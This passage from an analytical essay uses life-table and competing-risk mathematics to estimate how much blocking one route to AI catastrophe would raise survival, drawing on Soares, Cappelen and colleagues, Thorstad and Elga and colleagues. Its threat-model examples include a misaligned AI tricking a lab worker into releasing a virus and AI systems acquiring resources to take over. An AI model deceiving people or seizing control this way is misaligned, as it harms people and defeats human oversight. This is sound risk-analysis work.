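With $f = 0.18$, this is 1.9 years. An 80-year-old without the risk factor has roughly the same hazard rate as a 78-year-old with it. The actual gain is slightly smaller because the factor causes a smaller share of deaths among younger adults. Removing even a factor behind half of all deaths at every age would add only about 6.6 years.

Morton also applies the method to deaths in Singapore in 2023, 5.62 percent of which were attributable to high body-mass index, a measure of weight relative to height. Removing those deaths would add 0.56 years to life expectancy. The formula above gives 0.55, although it uses the slope from the invented population and ignores differences between ages. A factor that contributes to many diseases can still have a small effect on life expectancy, because the effect depends on the share of deaths it causes and the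 ages at which they occur.

Dependence also affects risk-deleted tables. Morton says that his calculation ignores competing risks, as cause-deleted tables usually do. People with a high body-mass index may also be poorer or less active than average, and would still be after losing weight. But dependence through a shared risk factor causes less error in these tables. A smoker cured of lung cancer still has a heart damaged by smoking, whereas preventing smoking protects both the lungs and the heart. Mackenbach and colleagues likewise conclude that competing causes should take away less of the gain when a programme acts on a shared risk factor than when it treats an advanced disease, so they prefer prevention, especially for cardiovascular disease.

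### Slowing ageing compared with curing one disease

Morton's mortality curve can also be used to estimate roughly how much slowing ageing would reduce mortality. Suppose that after age 50 the part of the hazard that rises with age grows 10 percent more slowly, so that its exponent falls from 0.105 to 0.0945 a year. That part would then be 10 percent lower than on the original curve at 60, 27 percent lower at 80 and 34 percent lower at 90.

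| Change to Morton's invented population | Years added to life expectancy at birth |
|---|---|
| Remove the risk factor behind up to 18% of deaths | 1.7 |
| Remove a quarter of deaths at every age | 2.9 |
| Slow ageing by 10% after 50 | 2.7 |
| Slow ageing by 20% after 50 | About 6 |

A 10 percent slowdown in ageing therefore produces nearly as large a gain as curing a disease that causes a quarter of all deaths, which is more than cancer's share in the United States in the 1970s. Doubling the slowdown more than doubles the gain. Slowing ageing lowers the hazard from every age-related disease at once, so people saved from one disease don't then face the old hazard rates from the others. Modelling a slowdown also avoids most of the problem of dependence between those diseases, because the calculation doesn't require knowing who would have died of which one.

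These figures compare the benefits of the two achievements but not their difficulty. Medicine can already cure some cancers, but a 10 percent slowdown in human ageing is hypothetical. The calculation also assumes that a treatment would slow every age-related disease equally. If it slowed heart disease and cancer but not dementia, more people would live long enough to die of dementia, which would reduce the gain.

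## What counts as a separate route to AI catastrophe

To delete a cause of death from a life table, a demographer needs a list of causes and a hazard rate for each. Death registration supplies both. Writers on AI risk have produced many lists of risks and many probabilities, but most of the listed items are not causes in this sense, and a probability attached to one of them can have more than one meaning.

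### Steps that all have to succeed

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Nate Soares, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI within our lifetimes above 90 percent. He argued that survival would require an unlikely chain of events, in reply to people who told him that he seemed to expect such a chain to end in disaster. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system that can do any intellectual work a person can, and "disjunctive" means that any one of several failures would be enough to cause catastrophe.

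His list has about fifteen conditions in three groups. The first concerns the world at large. For example, there must be a way to use an early AGI to keep the world from being destroyed, a leading developer must know of it, and governments must not get in the way. The second concerns alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and must do much of this work before they have an AGI to study. The third concerns the developer. Its managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and its staff must not leak the technology.

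Soares doesn't give these conditions separate probabilities, and without them we can infer very little from the length of the list. If there were fifteen conditions, and each had an 85 percent chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, humanity would survive with a probability of about 9 percent, which is close to his overall figure. If each had a 99 percent chance, the probability would be 86 percent.

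He also concedes that the conditions are not fully separate. A good enough technical solution might make up for poor coordination between developers, and a civilisation that can solve one of the problems can probably solve others. So the chance of survival is higher than the product of the chances of solving each problem. He is pessimistic mostly because he doubts that people will handle AGI competently.

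An unmet condition on this list is different from a cause of death, because failures of different conditions can lead to the same cause. Suppose a developer leaks its technology and a rival rushes to release a system that nobody can control, or nothing leaks but the developer's managers accept a fake solution and release such a system themselves. The cause of both catastrophes would be loss of control. Similarly, a man with a heart attack may need an ambulance to come quickly, a doctor to recognise the problem and a drug to work. If he dies, his death certificate will list a heart attack whichever of these went wrong. Eliminating late ambulances would make one step certain, but it would not delete heart attacks from the life table.

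Deleting an item from Soares's list therefore means making one step certain to succeed while the others can still fail. If there are fifteen steps, each with an 85 percent chance of success, securing one raises the chance of survival from 8.7 to 10.3 percent.

A failed step counts as a cause only if it would also bring about catastrophe when everything else went well. A reader of the post, titotal, objected that Soares assumes an early AGI out of control would almost certainly defeat humanity, without listing this as a premise. If people could often stop such a system, many failed steps would do no lasting harm.

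### The same risk written the other way round

One can also describe catastrophe by listing what must go wrong. For a particular AI system to take over, it would need goals that conflict with people's, its developers would have to fail to correct them, it would have to get access to money, computers or weapons, and it would have to be powerful enough to win. Catastrophe looks unlikely on this description because several things must happen together, but developers will build many systems. If each of twenty systems had an independent 5 percent chance of taking over, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 64 percent. Describing catastrophe as needing one failure or several therefore doesn't show how likely it is, so the argument has to be about the probabilities.

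*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, also describes catastrophe as a combination of failures. It names four layers of safety and assumes that humanity survives if any one works. The estimates in the paper are those of invented characters with different outlooks. Each percentage is the chance that a layer works if all the layers above it have failed.

| Layer of safety | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
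|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment: the goals of powerful AI systems keep them from destroying humanity | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight: people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
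| **Chance that humanity is destroyed** | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

The last row is the product of the four chances of failure, which for the pessimist is $0.9^4$, or 65.6 percent. The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly apply this factor to the chance of survival, which differs only by a factor of about three. They consider the strong optimist's confidence unjustified and conclude that the danger is at least about 5 percent. Someone who thinks there is an 80 percent chance that one of the two plateaus will save humanity would need to believe there is more than a 75 percent chance that alignment or oversight will work to get below 5 percent.

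They write that survival depends partly on whether the layers' weaknesses are independent. Their calculation does not assume independence, because each probability is conditional on the earlier layers having failed. This makes the probabilities harder to estimate. To fill in the row for oversight, one has to judge how well people would monitor AI systems after failing both to ban them and to align them. People who had failed at both might well be bad at oversight too.

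These layers are not causes of catastrophe either. In a footnote, Cappelen and colleagues set aside the question of how AI would destroy humanity, whether with weapons, an engineered virus or gradual economic disempowerment. Perfecting one layer would reduce the whole risk to zero, since one working layer is enough to prevent catastrophe. Deleting a cause of death leaves the other causes in place, so people saved from cancer can still die of heart disease.

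Another footnote raises a problem much like the difference between crude and net probability. Two companies might each send a boat to rescue you from a desert island, and you can board only one. If both boats come and you board the first company's, it is unclear whether the second company saved you too. Cappelen and colleagues answer that this doesn't matter for calculating your chance of survival, as long as you use the probability that the second company sends a boat when the first does not.

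### Endings that compete

Loss of control, misuse and gradual loss of human influence fit a cause-deleted life table much better. Each could cause a catastrophe by itself, and if one destroys humanity, the others no longer can. Blocking one leaves the others open. None of the works discussed here proposes using a life table this way, so the comparison needs some rules that demographers already have but writers on AI risk lack.

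One rule must define the terminal event. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, near-extinction and a loss of autonomy so severe that humans can no longer make meaningful choices as catastrophes. They don't count a future in which AI systems hold political power but leave people largely free in their personal lives. Under their definition, some versions of gradual loss of influence would be catastrophes, and others would be comparable to a nonfatal chronic illness.

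Another rule has to assign each catastrophe to one route. For deaths, the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases uses the underlying cause, meaning the disease or injury that started the chain of events leading to death. If lung cancer leads to fatal pneumonia, the death counts as a cancer death. The rule can be arbitrary when someone has several serious illnesses, but it gives every death exactly one cause.

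There is no agreed rule like this for AI. One could classify a catastrophe by whose aim started the chain of events. If a terrorist group wants mass deaths and uses AI to design a virus, the route is misuse. If an AI system with goals that nobody intended tricks a laboratory worker into releasing a virus, the route is loss of control, even though a person released it. Some cases would still be difficult, such as one mentioned by Cappelen and colleagues in which an AI system gives only a little extra help to an already powerful terrorist organisation. One might say that terrorism destroyed humanity and that AI merely contributed.

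The field is far from a classification of causes, as the largest attempt at a common list shows. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 categories of risk. The categories come from earlier work that collected 1,725 documented risks from 74 frameworks and sorted most of them into the category that fitted best. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some categories overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities".

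The list also mixes endings with factors that make them more likely. One category is competition between developers, which may lead them to release unsafe systems. Competition resembles a risk factor such as smoking more than a cause of death such as lung cancer. Calculating the effect of removing it would require something like a risk-deleted life table, with an estimate of how much competition adds to the hazard from each ending.

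### How the list changes the result

Suppose the three endings are independent, and each would have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe this century if it were the only one. The chance of surviving all three is $0.8^3$, or 51.2 percent. Blocking misuse raises that chance to 64 percent.

If we divide misuse into three equally likely routes (biological attacks, cyberattacks and a seizure of power by a small group), each must have a net probability of about 7.2 percent to keep the total risk from misuse the same. The chance of survival is still 51.2 percent, but blocking biological attacks raises it only to 55.2 percent. "Blocking one route" now adds 4 percentage points instead of almost 13, although the underlying risks are the same.

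| Routes on the list | Route blocked | Survival before | Survival after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Misuse | 51.2% | 64.0% |
| 5 | Biological attacks | 51.2% | 55.2% |
| 5 | All three kinds of misuse | 51.2% | 64.0% |

Anyone could make blocking a route look nearly useless by dividing the list of routes finely enough, or very valuable by using broad categories. A commenter on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* points out that defining the risk from misaligned AI narrowly can also lower its estimate, because some of the danger is then counted as general AI risk. The commenter suggests giving the more general estimate as well.

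Similarly, deleting lung cancer adds less to life expectancy than deleting all cancers. The right comparison depends on whether a treatment would work against one cancer or all of them, which the official classification can't settle. But by using that classification, two demographers who both delete "cancer" can remove the same deaths.

People who study AI risk don't agree even on the main divisions. *We made a map of the doom debate* (Herrington, 2026) describes an online tree of possible catastrophes that Herrington made with other participants in AI Safety Camp, a research programme. The tree first separates worlds in which AI makes a catastrophe more likely from those in which it doesn't, then separates dangers involving a single AI system from those involving several. Single-system dangers are also divided by whether the system has an internal model of the harm it is causing and whether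 it expects that harm. The basic tree has no separate branch for misuse. One reader called the question about an internal model basically irrelevant and wanted to know how fast AI would advance and whether governments would take extinction seriously. Herrington and the others had included the question partly because "AI" also covers much simpler systems, such as software that a nuclear power might trust to detect missiles and retaliate.

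For the life-table calculation, the best way to divide routes is probably to match them to the measures someone could take. If a single measure would stop both biological attacks and cyberattacks, there is little point in deleting them separately. If a measure would stop only some biological attacks, deleting the whole biological route overstates the measure's effect.

### What a forecast for one route means

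Suppose a forecaster says there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe from misuse this century. This might be a crude probability, with the other routes still open, or a net probability, with every other route closed.

If two independent routes each have a net probability of 50 percent, the chance of surviving both is 25 percent and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If the hazard rates are constant, they must be equal, so each route's crude probability is half of 75 percent, or 37.5 percent. The crude probability is lower than the net probability because both routes would have led to catastrophe in a quarter of cases.

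If the two 50 percent figures were crude probabilities instead, they would add up to 100 percent, and catastrophe would be certain. With equal and independent hazards, blocking one route would not prevent it, because the other route would eventually lead to catastrophe on its own.

| Forecast for each of two routes | Reading | Survival with both open | Survival with one blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
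| 50% | Net | 25% | 50% |
| 50% | Crude | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | Net | 81% | 90% |
| 10% | Crude | 80% | 89.4% |

Whether the forecasts are read as net or crude makes little difference when the total risk is low, because two unlikely events would rarely both have happened. The difference is large when the total risk is high or there are many routes. With ten routes at 9 percent each, the chance of survival is 39 percent if the forecasts are net and 10 percent if they are crude.

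Crude forecasts can also make people who agree about one route appear to disagree about it. For example, two people might both put the net probability of catastrophe from misuse at 20 percent, while one puts the net probability for loss of control at 10 percent and the other puts it at 90 percent. If the hazards from the two routes stay in proportion over time, the first person's crude probability for misuse is 19 percent and the second person's is 8 percent. The second person's figure is lower only because they think loss of control is more likely to cause a catastrophe before misuse does.

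Soares's remarks on misuse are closer to a net reading, because they describe misuse in a world that has avoided catastrophe from misalignment. He leaves misuse out of his 90 percent and says the remaining danger from it would be much more moderate if humanity had already met all the conditions on his list. He gives no number for that danger. Anyone who accepts his figure for misalignment must give misuse a crude probability below 10 percent, however dangerous misuse would be alone.

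### Forecasts from 2026

The wording of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) favours the crude reading. In May and June 2026, the institute surveyed its expert panel about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. If AI advances rapidly by 2030, the median expert gives a 10 percent chance of an AI-related catastrophe of this size by 2100 and a 15 percent chance of one from any cause. The experts were considering a world in which wars and pandemics can still happen, and the 10 percent is meant to be part of the 15 percent.

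The choice of reading makes little difference here. If we treat the two medians as one person's forecast, AI accounts for two thirds of the risk. If the risks are also independent and their hazards stay in proportion, the net probability for AI is $1-0.85^{2/3}$, or 10.3 percent.

The rule for assigning catastrophes to causes matters more. Forecasters who attributed a large share of the risk to AI argued that it is becoming hard to imagine any kind of catastrophe that doesn't involve AI. Those who attributed a smaller share thought the other dangers would be substantial even without AI. Two people could therefore expect the same pandemic and record it under different causes.

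The Forecasting Research Institute did ask what kinds of harm people expected, but only for much smaller events, those causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Forecasters most often named errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks. These answers can't be used to divide the 10 percent among routes, because the most common kind of smaller event may not be the most likely way to kill hundreds of millions of people.

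The numbers in Herrington's tree can also be read as crude probabilities. The main number on each branch is the probability that the world is in that branch and the catastrophe happens. When branches divide the same possibilities, their numbers add up to the number above them, as crude probabilities do. But visitors supply the numbers, and the tree's ready-made examples are AI-generated guesses at what well-known people believe.

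The forecasts that Saeri and colleagues collected are the most detailed, but they can't be crude probabilities of a single terminal event. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments carry on as they are, and gave the other six more than 5 percent. These add up to at least 210 percent, while crude probabilities of one event can't total more than 100 percent.

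This is because the categories overlap and the outcomes are not terminal. Catastrophic harm here can mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and the world could suffer such harm from a cyberattack one year and from false information the next. The figures therefore describe how likely each kind of harm is to happen at all. They don't fit a cause-deleted table, which assumes that each catastrophe prevents the others.

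None of these three sources therefore provides the set of figures that the calculation needs for loss of control, misuse and gradual loss of influence as competing causes of the same terminal event.

### Hazard rates without deaths

Even perfectly worded forecasts would be much weaker evidence than death records. The United States alone registers about three million deaths a year, so a demographer's estimate of the cancer hazard rate at age 75 barely changes from one year to the next. No AI catastrophe of the kind discussed here has happened, so forecasters have no events from which to estimate a rate.

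The absence of a catastrophe so far is very weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose we start counting with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and assume a constant hazard rate, even though AI systems have since become much more capable. Nearly four years without a catastrophe would then rule out, at the usual 95 percent level, only rates above about 75 percent a year. The count also could not include a catastrophe that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it.

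Estimates of the chance of extinction from AI vary widely. Herrington reports that the computer scientist Yann LeCun puts it below 0.01 percent and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts it above 99.99 percent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave an average of 14.4 percent for extinction within a century, with individual answers from almost zero to near certainty. It concludes that no objective probability is available, but considers the experts' subjective estimates useful for setting priorities.

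Evidence about smaller accidents will accumulate. The median expert in the institute's survey thinks there is a 62 percent chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Such events would let us check which forecasters had judged smaller accidents well. Trusting those forecasters about extinction would still mean assuming that they are also good at judging much larger and stranger events.

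A forecast of extinction is also very hard to check. If 59 percent of newborns are supposed to reach 80, a demographer can follow a large group and see whether about 59 percent do. But there is only one world to follow, and if it reaches 2100 safely, that would be unsurprising if the risk of extinction by then had been 1 percent and quite possible if it had been 50 percent. A life-table calculation can show what either estimate implies, but not which one is right.

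## How much blocking one AI route adds to the chance of survival

Nobody has reliable figures for the separate routes, but invented ones are enough to work out what blocking a route would do. Assume that the routes are independent. Let $q_i$ be the net probability of catastrophe by route $i$ over the whole period of danger, and $s_i = 1 - q_i$ the chance of surviving that route. Humanity has to survive all of them, so its overall chance is the product

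$$S = s_1\,s_2 \cdots s_n$$

Blocking route $i$ replaces $s_i$ with 1. The chance of survival then rises by

$$\Delta S = q_i \prod_{j \neq i} s_j$$

This is the chance that route $i$ would have caused a catastrophe, times the chance that none of the others would have.

### Five equal routes

Suppose there are five routes, and that each has a net probability of either 50 percent or 10 percent.

| Routes blocked | Survival if each route has 50% | Survival if each route has 10% |
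|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 59.0% |
| One | 6.3% | 65.6% |
| Two | 12.5% | 72.9% |
| Three | 25.0% | 81.0% |
| Four | 50.0% | 90.0% |
| All five | 100% | 100% |

If five independent routes each have a 50 percent chance of destroying humanity, blocking one adds only 3.1 percentage points to the chance of survival. If each has a 10 percent chance, blocking one adds 6.6 points. Blocking a 50 percent route removes a much bigger danger but adds less to survival because the other four routes would still destroy humanity about 94 percent of the time, compared with about 34 percent for the 10 percent routes.

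The relative gains are in the opposite order. Blocking a 50 percent route doubles the chance of survival, and blocking a 10 percent route raises it by about 11 percent. Dividing the gain by $S$ gives $q_i/(1-q_i)$, which does not depend on the other routes. So an expert who knows only about misuse could correctly say that blocking a 50 percent risk from misuse would double humanity's chance of survival. But the expert would need to estimate the risk from the other routes to say whether that chance would rise from 3 to 6 percent or from 50 to 100 percent.

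The relative gain is enough to rank measures, since the same $S$ applies to all of them, but deciding whether a measure is worth its cost requires the absolute gain.

Judging each project alone can therefore lead a funder to reject a programme that is worthwhile as a whole. Suppose a government would pay to block a route only if doing so added at least 5 points to the chance of survival. With five independent routes that each carry a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, it would reject every project, because blocking any one route alone adds only 3.1 points. Blocking all five would add 96.9 points, or about 19 per project.

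*Universal Doomsday* (2013) uses the same product for civilisations in general. It considers civilisations that face $N$ independent threats and treats every possible survival rate for each threat as equally likely. The average rate is then one half, so the chance of surviving all the threats is $2^{-N}$ before any further evidence is considered. For five threats, that is the same 3.1 percent.

The one half here only reflects ignorance, so splitting one of the five threats into two would lower the answer to 1.6 percent even though no one had learned anything.

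### A small risk before a large one

Blocking one route adds less to the chance of survival when the other routes are more dangerous. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that an engineered pandemic destroys humanity in 2030 and, if humanity survives that, a 99 percent chance that AI destroys it in 2040. The chance of surviving both is $0.99 \times 0.01$, or 0.99 percent. Preventing the pandemic raises this to 1 percent, a gain of 0.01 percentage points. If AI posed no danger, preventing the same pandemic would raise the chance of survival from 99 to 100 percent, a gain 100 times as large.

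In 99 out of 100 cases where preventing the pandemic saves humanity, AI destroys humanity ten years later, much as a patient can survive cancer and then die of heart disease.

Real estimates are usually less lopsided. Ajeya Cotra, in *Ajeya's quick takes*, a forum post from October 2025, put the existential risk (the risk of extinction or of permanently losing humanity's potential) from AI at roughly 20 to 30 percent and from biology at 1 to 3 percent. If we treat 25 and 2 percent as independent net probabilities, the chance of survival is 73.5 percent. Removing the biological risk adds 1.5 percentage points, compared with 2 if there were no risk from AI. Removing the AI risk adds 24.5 points.

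Cotra nevertheless thought that many people with general skills should move from AI safety to biosecurity. She considered biosecurity more neglected, with plenty of straightforward work that could greatly reduce the problem. On the figures above, work that halved the biological risk would add 0.75 points to the chance of survival. To match that, work on AI would have to lower the AI risk from 25 to about 24.2 percent, a relative cut of about 3 percent. The case for switching therefore depends on whether the same people could achieve that cut, and the survival product doesn't show whether they could.

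### Delay and escape

These calculations assume that the danger eventually ends, as it might if people learn to build advanced AI safely or reliably agree not to build it. This is the main difference from the analogy with causes of death, since a person's risk of dying never ends.

Suppose five routes to catastrophe each have a constant hazard rate of 1 percent a year. If the danger never ends, the expected wait for a catastrophe is $1/0.05 = 20$ years. Blocking one route lengthens the wait to $1/0.04 = 25$ years, but catastrophe is still certain eventually. If the danger ends after 30 years, blocking one route raises the chance of survival from $e^{-1.5}$, or 22.3 percent, to $e^{-1.2}$, or 30.1 percent.

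| Danger lasts | Survival, five routes open | Survival, one blocked | Gain in points | Survival multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 77.9% | 81.9% | 4.0 | 1.05 |
| 20 years | 36.8% | 44.9% | 8.1 | 1.22 |
| 30 years | 22.3% | 30.1% | 7.8 | 1.35 |
| 50 years | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3 | 1.65 |
| 100 years | 0.67% | 1.83% | 1.16 | 2.72 |
| For ever | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

The gain in percentage points peaks when the danger lasts about 22 years. It is smaller if the danger is much shorter, because the blocked route would have had little time to cause a catastrophe, and if the danger is much longer, because one of the other four routes almost always causes one. The relative gain keeps growing as the danger lasts longer, but the chance of survival it multiplies shrinks towards zero.

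The chance of surviving a fixed period depends on each hazard's total over that period, not on when it occurs. A route whose hazard adds up to 0.3 has a net probability of $1-e^{-0.3}$, about 26 percent, whether the hazard is spread evenly over the 30 years or concentrated in the last two.

Nobody knows when the danger would end, so it may be more realistic to give escape a rate of its own. Suppose people make the world permanently safe from AI at a hazard rate of 2 percent a year. Escape then competes with the five routes, each with a rate of 1 percent, and whichever happens first determines the outcome. The chance of escaping first is $2/7$, or 28.6 percent. Blocking one route raises it to $2/6$, or 33.3 percent, because a longer wait for catastrophe gives people more time to reach safety. Doubling the rate of escape instead would raise it further, to $4/9$, or 44.4 percent.

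Delaying a catastrophe has value even if the catastrophe still happens. Five more years of life for everyone alive would add more to life expectancy than curing cancer would, by most estimates.

### A time of perils

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad studies the difference between delay and escape, dividing risk by century instead of by route. He starts from a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century has the same value, $v$, and the same existential risk, $r$. The expected value of the future is then $v(1-r)/r$, which is only four centuries' worth if $r$ is 20 percent.

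In this model, cutting this century's risk by a fraction $f$ is worth $fv$, whatever the value of $r$. Even removing the risk completely is worth no more than one extra century. Halving a 20 percent risk is worth the same as halving a 2 percent risk because, although the measure is more likely to prevent a catastrophe when the risk is higher, the world it saves will not last as long.

Thorstad then supposes that the high risk lasts for only $N$ centuries, a period that he calls the time of perils, after a phrase of Carl Sagan's. The chance of getting through it is $(1-r)^N$. Cutting the risk in the first century by a fraction $f$ raises that chance by

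$$f\,r\,(1-r)^{N-1}$$

Reducing the risk in one century raises the chance of long-run survival by the risk removed times the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries. The formula is the same as for blocking a route, with the remaining centuries in place of the remaining routes.

The value of reducing risk now depends heavily on how long the dangerous period lasts. Thorstad calculates the value of a 10 percent cut in this century's risk when $r$ is 20 percent. If the period lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01 percent a century, the cut is worth 160 centuries like the present one. If the period lasts 50 centuries, the cut is worth a tenth of a century.

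He doubts that the period will be short. If new technology explains why the risk is high now, later technology could raise it further. He considers whether growing wisdom or wealth, or settling other planets, might end the danger, and finds the case for each too weak. Settling other planets, for instance, would mainly protect people from natural disasters. Ord puts the existential risk from those at one in ten thousand over a century, compared with one in six from all causes.

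Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI might end the time of perils, perhaps by helping a single authority to manage every other risk. This is one of the main ways people propose that the danger from AI could end, so his doubts about the other arguments leave it largely open whether it will. It would also be enough here for the danger from AI to end, even if other existential risks continued.

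### Why the gain from curing cancer is smaller

Even if the danger never ends, blocking one of five equally likely routes lengthens the expected wait before a catastrophe by 25 percent. Cancer also accounts for about a fifth of American deaths, but eliminating it would add only around 4 percent to life expectancy.

This is because the invented hazard rates don't rise. If people block a route that would have destroyed them in year 40, they can expect to survive another 25 years, whereas someone saved from cancer at 75 faces a hazard from other diseases that is already high and rises every year.

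But the hazard from AI might well rise, because AI systems are improving quickly and each improvement could make every route more dangerous. If all five hazards are equal and grow at the same exponential rate, blocking one lowers the total by a fifth. The total returns to its old level after $\ln(1.25)/\ln 2$, or about 0.32, doubling times. If the hazards double every two years, blocking a route therefore delays catastrophe by only about eight months.

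Blocking one AI route would add little, as curing cancer does, if the hazards from the different routes rose steeply together and never came down. If the danger ends, the steepness of the rise matters much less, because survival then depends only on the accumulated hazard.

### Dividing a budget between routes

Usually nobody can block a route completely, and the practical problem is how to divide limited money among several. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, solved a simple version of this problem. They assume that the risks are independent and that the chance of surviving each rises in proportion to the money spent on it:

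$$s_i(v_i) = s_i + a_i v_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the chance of surviving risk $i$ with no extra spending, $v_i$ is the extra spending on that risk, and $a_i$ measures how effectively spending reduces it. The aim is to maximize the product of all the $s_i(v_i)$.

It is easier to work with the logarithm of the product, which is a sum. An extra dollar on risk $i$ raises that sum by

$$\frac{a_i}{s_i + a_i v_i} = \frac{1}{c_i + v_i}, \qquad c_i = \frac{s_i}{a_i}$$

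The next dollar should therefore always go to the risk with the lowest $c_i + v_i$. Spending starts with the risk that has the lowest ratio $c_i$ of baseline survival to responsiveness. When $c_i + v_i$ for that risk reaches the next lowest ratio, further money goes to both risks, and so on until the budget runs out, which may leave some risks with nothing.

A low chance of surviving a risk is thus a reason to spend more on reducing it. Elga and colleagues give the example of two catastrophes that humanity would survive with probabilities of 4 and 40 percent. Raising the first from 4 to 9 percent makes the chance of surviving both $0.09 \times 0.40 = 3.6$ percent. Raising the second from 40 to 80 percent makes it $0.04 \times 0.80 = 3.2$ percent. The five-point increase helps more because it more than doubles one of the factors, while the forty-point increase only doubles the other.

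With three invented AI routes, the method works like this:

| Route | Chance of surviving it now | Points added by the whole budget | Ratio $c_i$ | Best share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 20% | 40 | 0.5 | 65% |
| Misuse | 40% | 50 | 0.8 | 35% |
| Gradual loss of influence | 90% | 9 | 10 | 0 |

The best division of the budget raises the chance of surviving all three routes from 7.2 to 23.8 percent, while an even split raises it to 17.6 percent. Money is most effective against misuse, but spending the whole budget there raises the overall chance to just 16.2 percent, because the chance of surviving loss of control stays at 20 percent.

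The model assumes that the last dollar spent on a risk does as much good as the first. Elga and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic in most cases. If returns diminish, the best division of spending across risks will usually be more even than the model's.

### What people do with such a budget

In their first experiment, Elga and colleagues asked Americans how they would divide $100 million among three risks if they ran an organisation that works to reduce existential risk. They used the answers of 783 people, who each worked on six of 120 problems.

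The participants spread the money too evenly across the three risks. On a scale from 0 (one risk gets everything) to about 1.10 (each gets a third), the best allocations averaged 0.83 and the participants' averaged 1.03. They correctly gave more to risks where money was more effective, but they didn't give nearly enough extra to risks with a low chance of survival.

A simple formula that treats survival and responsiveness as separate considerations described participants' choices better than the optimal solution did. Elga and colleagues also fitted the formula to the optimal allocations to find the weights people should have used. Participants gave responsiveness about 80 percent of its optimal weight, but baseline survival only about 27 percent.

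A second experiment tested whether a clearer presentation would help. One group of 797 people saw how much the money would raise the chance of avoiding each disaster, instead of how much it would reduce the chance of the disaster. Another 492 also saw the factor by which the whole budget would multiply that chance, which contains the information needed to find the optimal solution. Neither group did better. The multiplying factor seems to have confused people, because 59 percent of those who took part in the second group failed a check of attention and understanding, compared with about a third in the other two conditions.

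The three samples total 2,072 people, all members of the public. Elga and colleagues recommend repeating the work with policymakers before drawing strong conclusions about how societies should act.

A different kind of experiment supports the same conclusion. In *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, participants earned money over 100 rounds, with a 2.5, 5 or 10 percent chance in each round of losing everything and being eliminated. They could pay to halve the risk in the current round. They paid too much to reduce the small risks and too little to reduce the large ones, and lost everything more often than they would have with the best strategy.

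### The worst-first heuristic

Some earlier experiments seem to have found the opposite bias. Lewis, Feiler and Adner (2022), in *The Worst-First Heuristic*, report nine experiments with 3,653 people who had to improve their odds of success when it required two independent events. Suppose one event has a 20 percent chance and the other 40 percent. Raising the first to 35 percent or the second to 70 percent gives the same overall chance of 14 percent, so a rational person should not care which to improve. People preferred to improve the less likely event, even when the alternative was to raise the 40 percent chance to 74 percent, which gives a higher overall chance.

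In the first experiment, 252 people could improve their odds of winning a small bonus by repeatedly typing "ab". They agreed to type in 59 percent of cases when it would make the less likely of two events more probable, and in 49 percent when it would do so for the more likely one, although the effect on their chance of winning was practically the same. In a second experiment, improving the more likely event helped slightly more, but the 248 participants were still 5 to 9 points less willing to do it. Lewis and colleagues think the biggest obstacle attracts attention and feels most urgent, so people judge any improvement by what it does to that obstacle.

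One group of researchers therefore finds that people do too much about the worst risk, and the other finds that they do too little, perhaps partly because the tasks differ. People dividing a budget tend to give something to every risk, which takes money from the worst risk when it deserves most of the budget. Lewis and colleagues only let people accept or reject improvements, or choose between them, so nobody could divide the money among all the risks.

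The habit of spreading can't explain everything, though. In the example with 20 and 40 percent, someone who could divide a budget between the two improvements should split it evenly under Elga's model. The formula fitted to the participants in Elga's first experiment predicts that people would put about 62 percent of the budget on the more likely event, whereas Lewis's participants leaned towards the less likely one. This comparison is rough, because the formula comes from problems with three risks, but it suggests that the two sets of results really disagree.

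Attention may also matter. Lewis and colleagues saw signs of a bias towards the more likely event among people who paid little attention or misunderstood the task, perhaps because its improvements look larger in percentage points. Dividing $100 million among three risks with six different numbers is harder than deciding whether to type, so more of Elga's participants may have simply compared percentage points. The form of the question matters too, since the worst-first bias disappeared when people chose between two separate lotteries instead of improving one they already had.

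Both sets of results suggest that officials should not compare routes by intuition. Elga and colleagues recommend showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each labelled with its effect on total risk. This should help, but perhaps not completely, because people in one of Lewis's experiments still favoured the less likely event when they could see the effect on their overall chance of success.

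### When every risk is small

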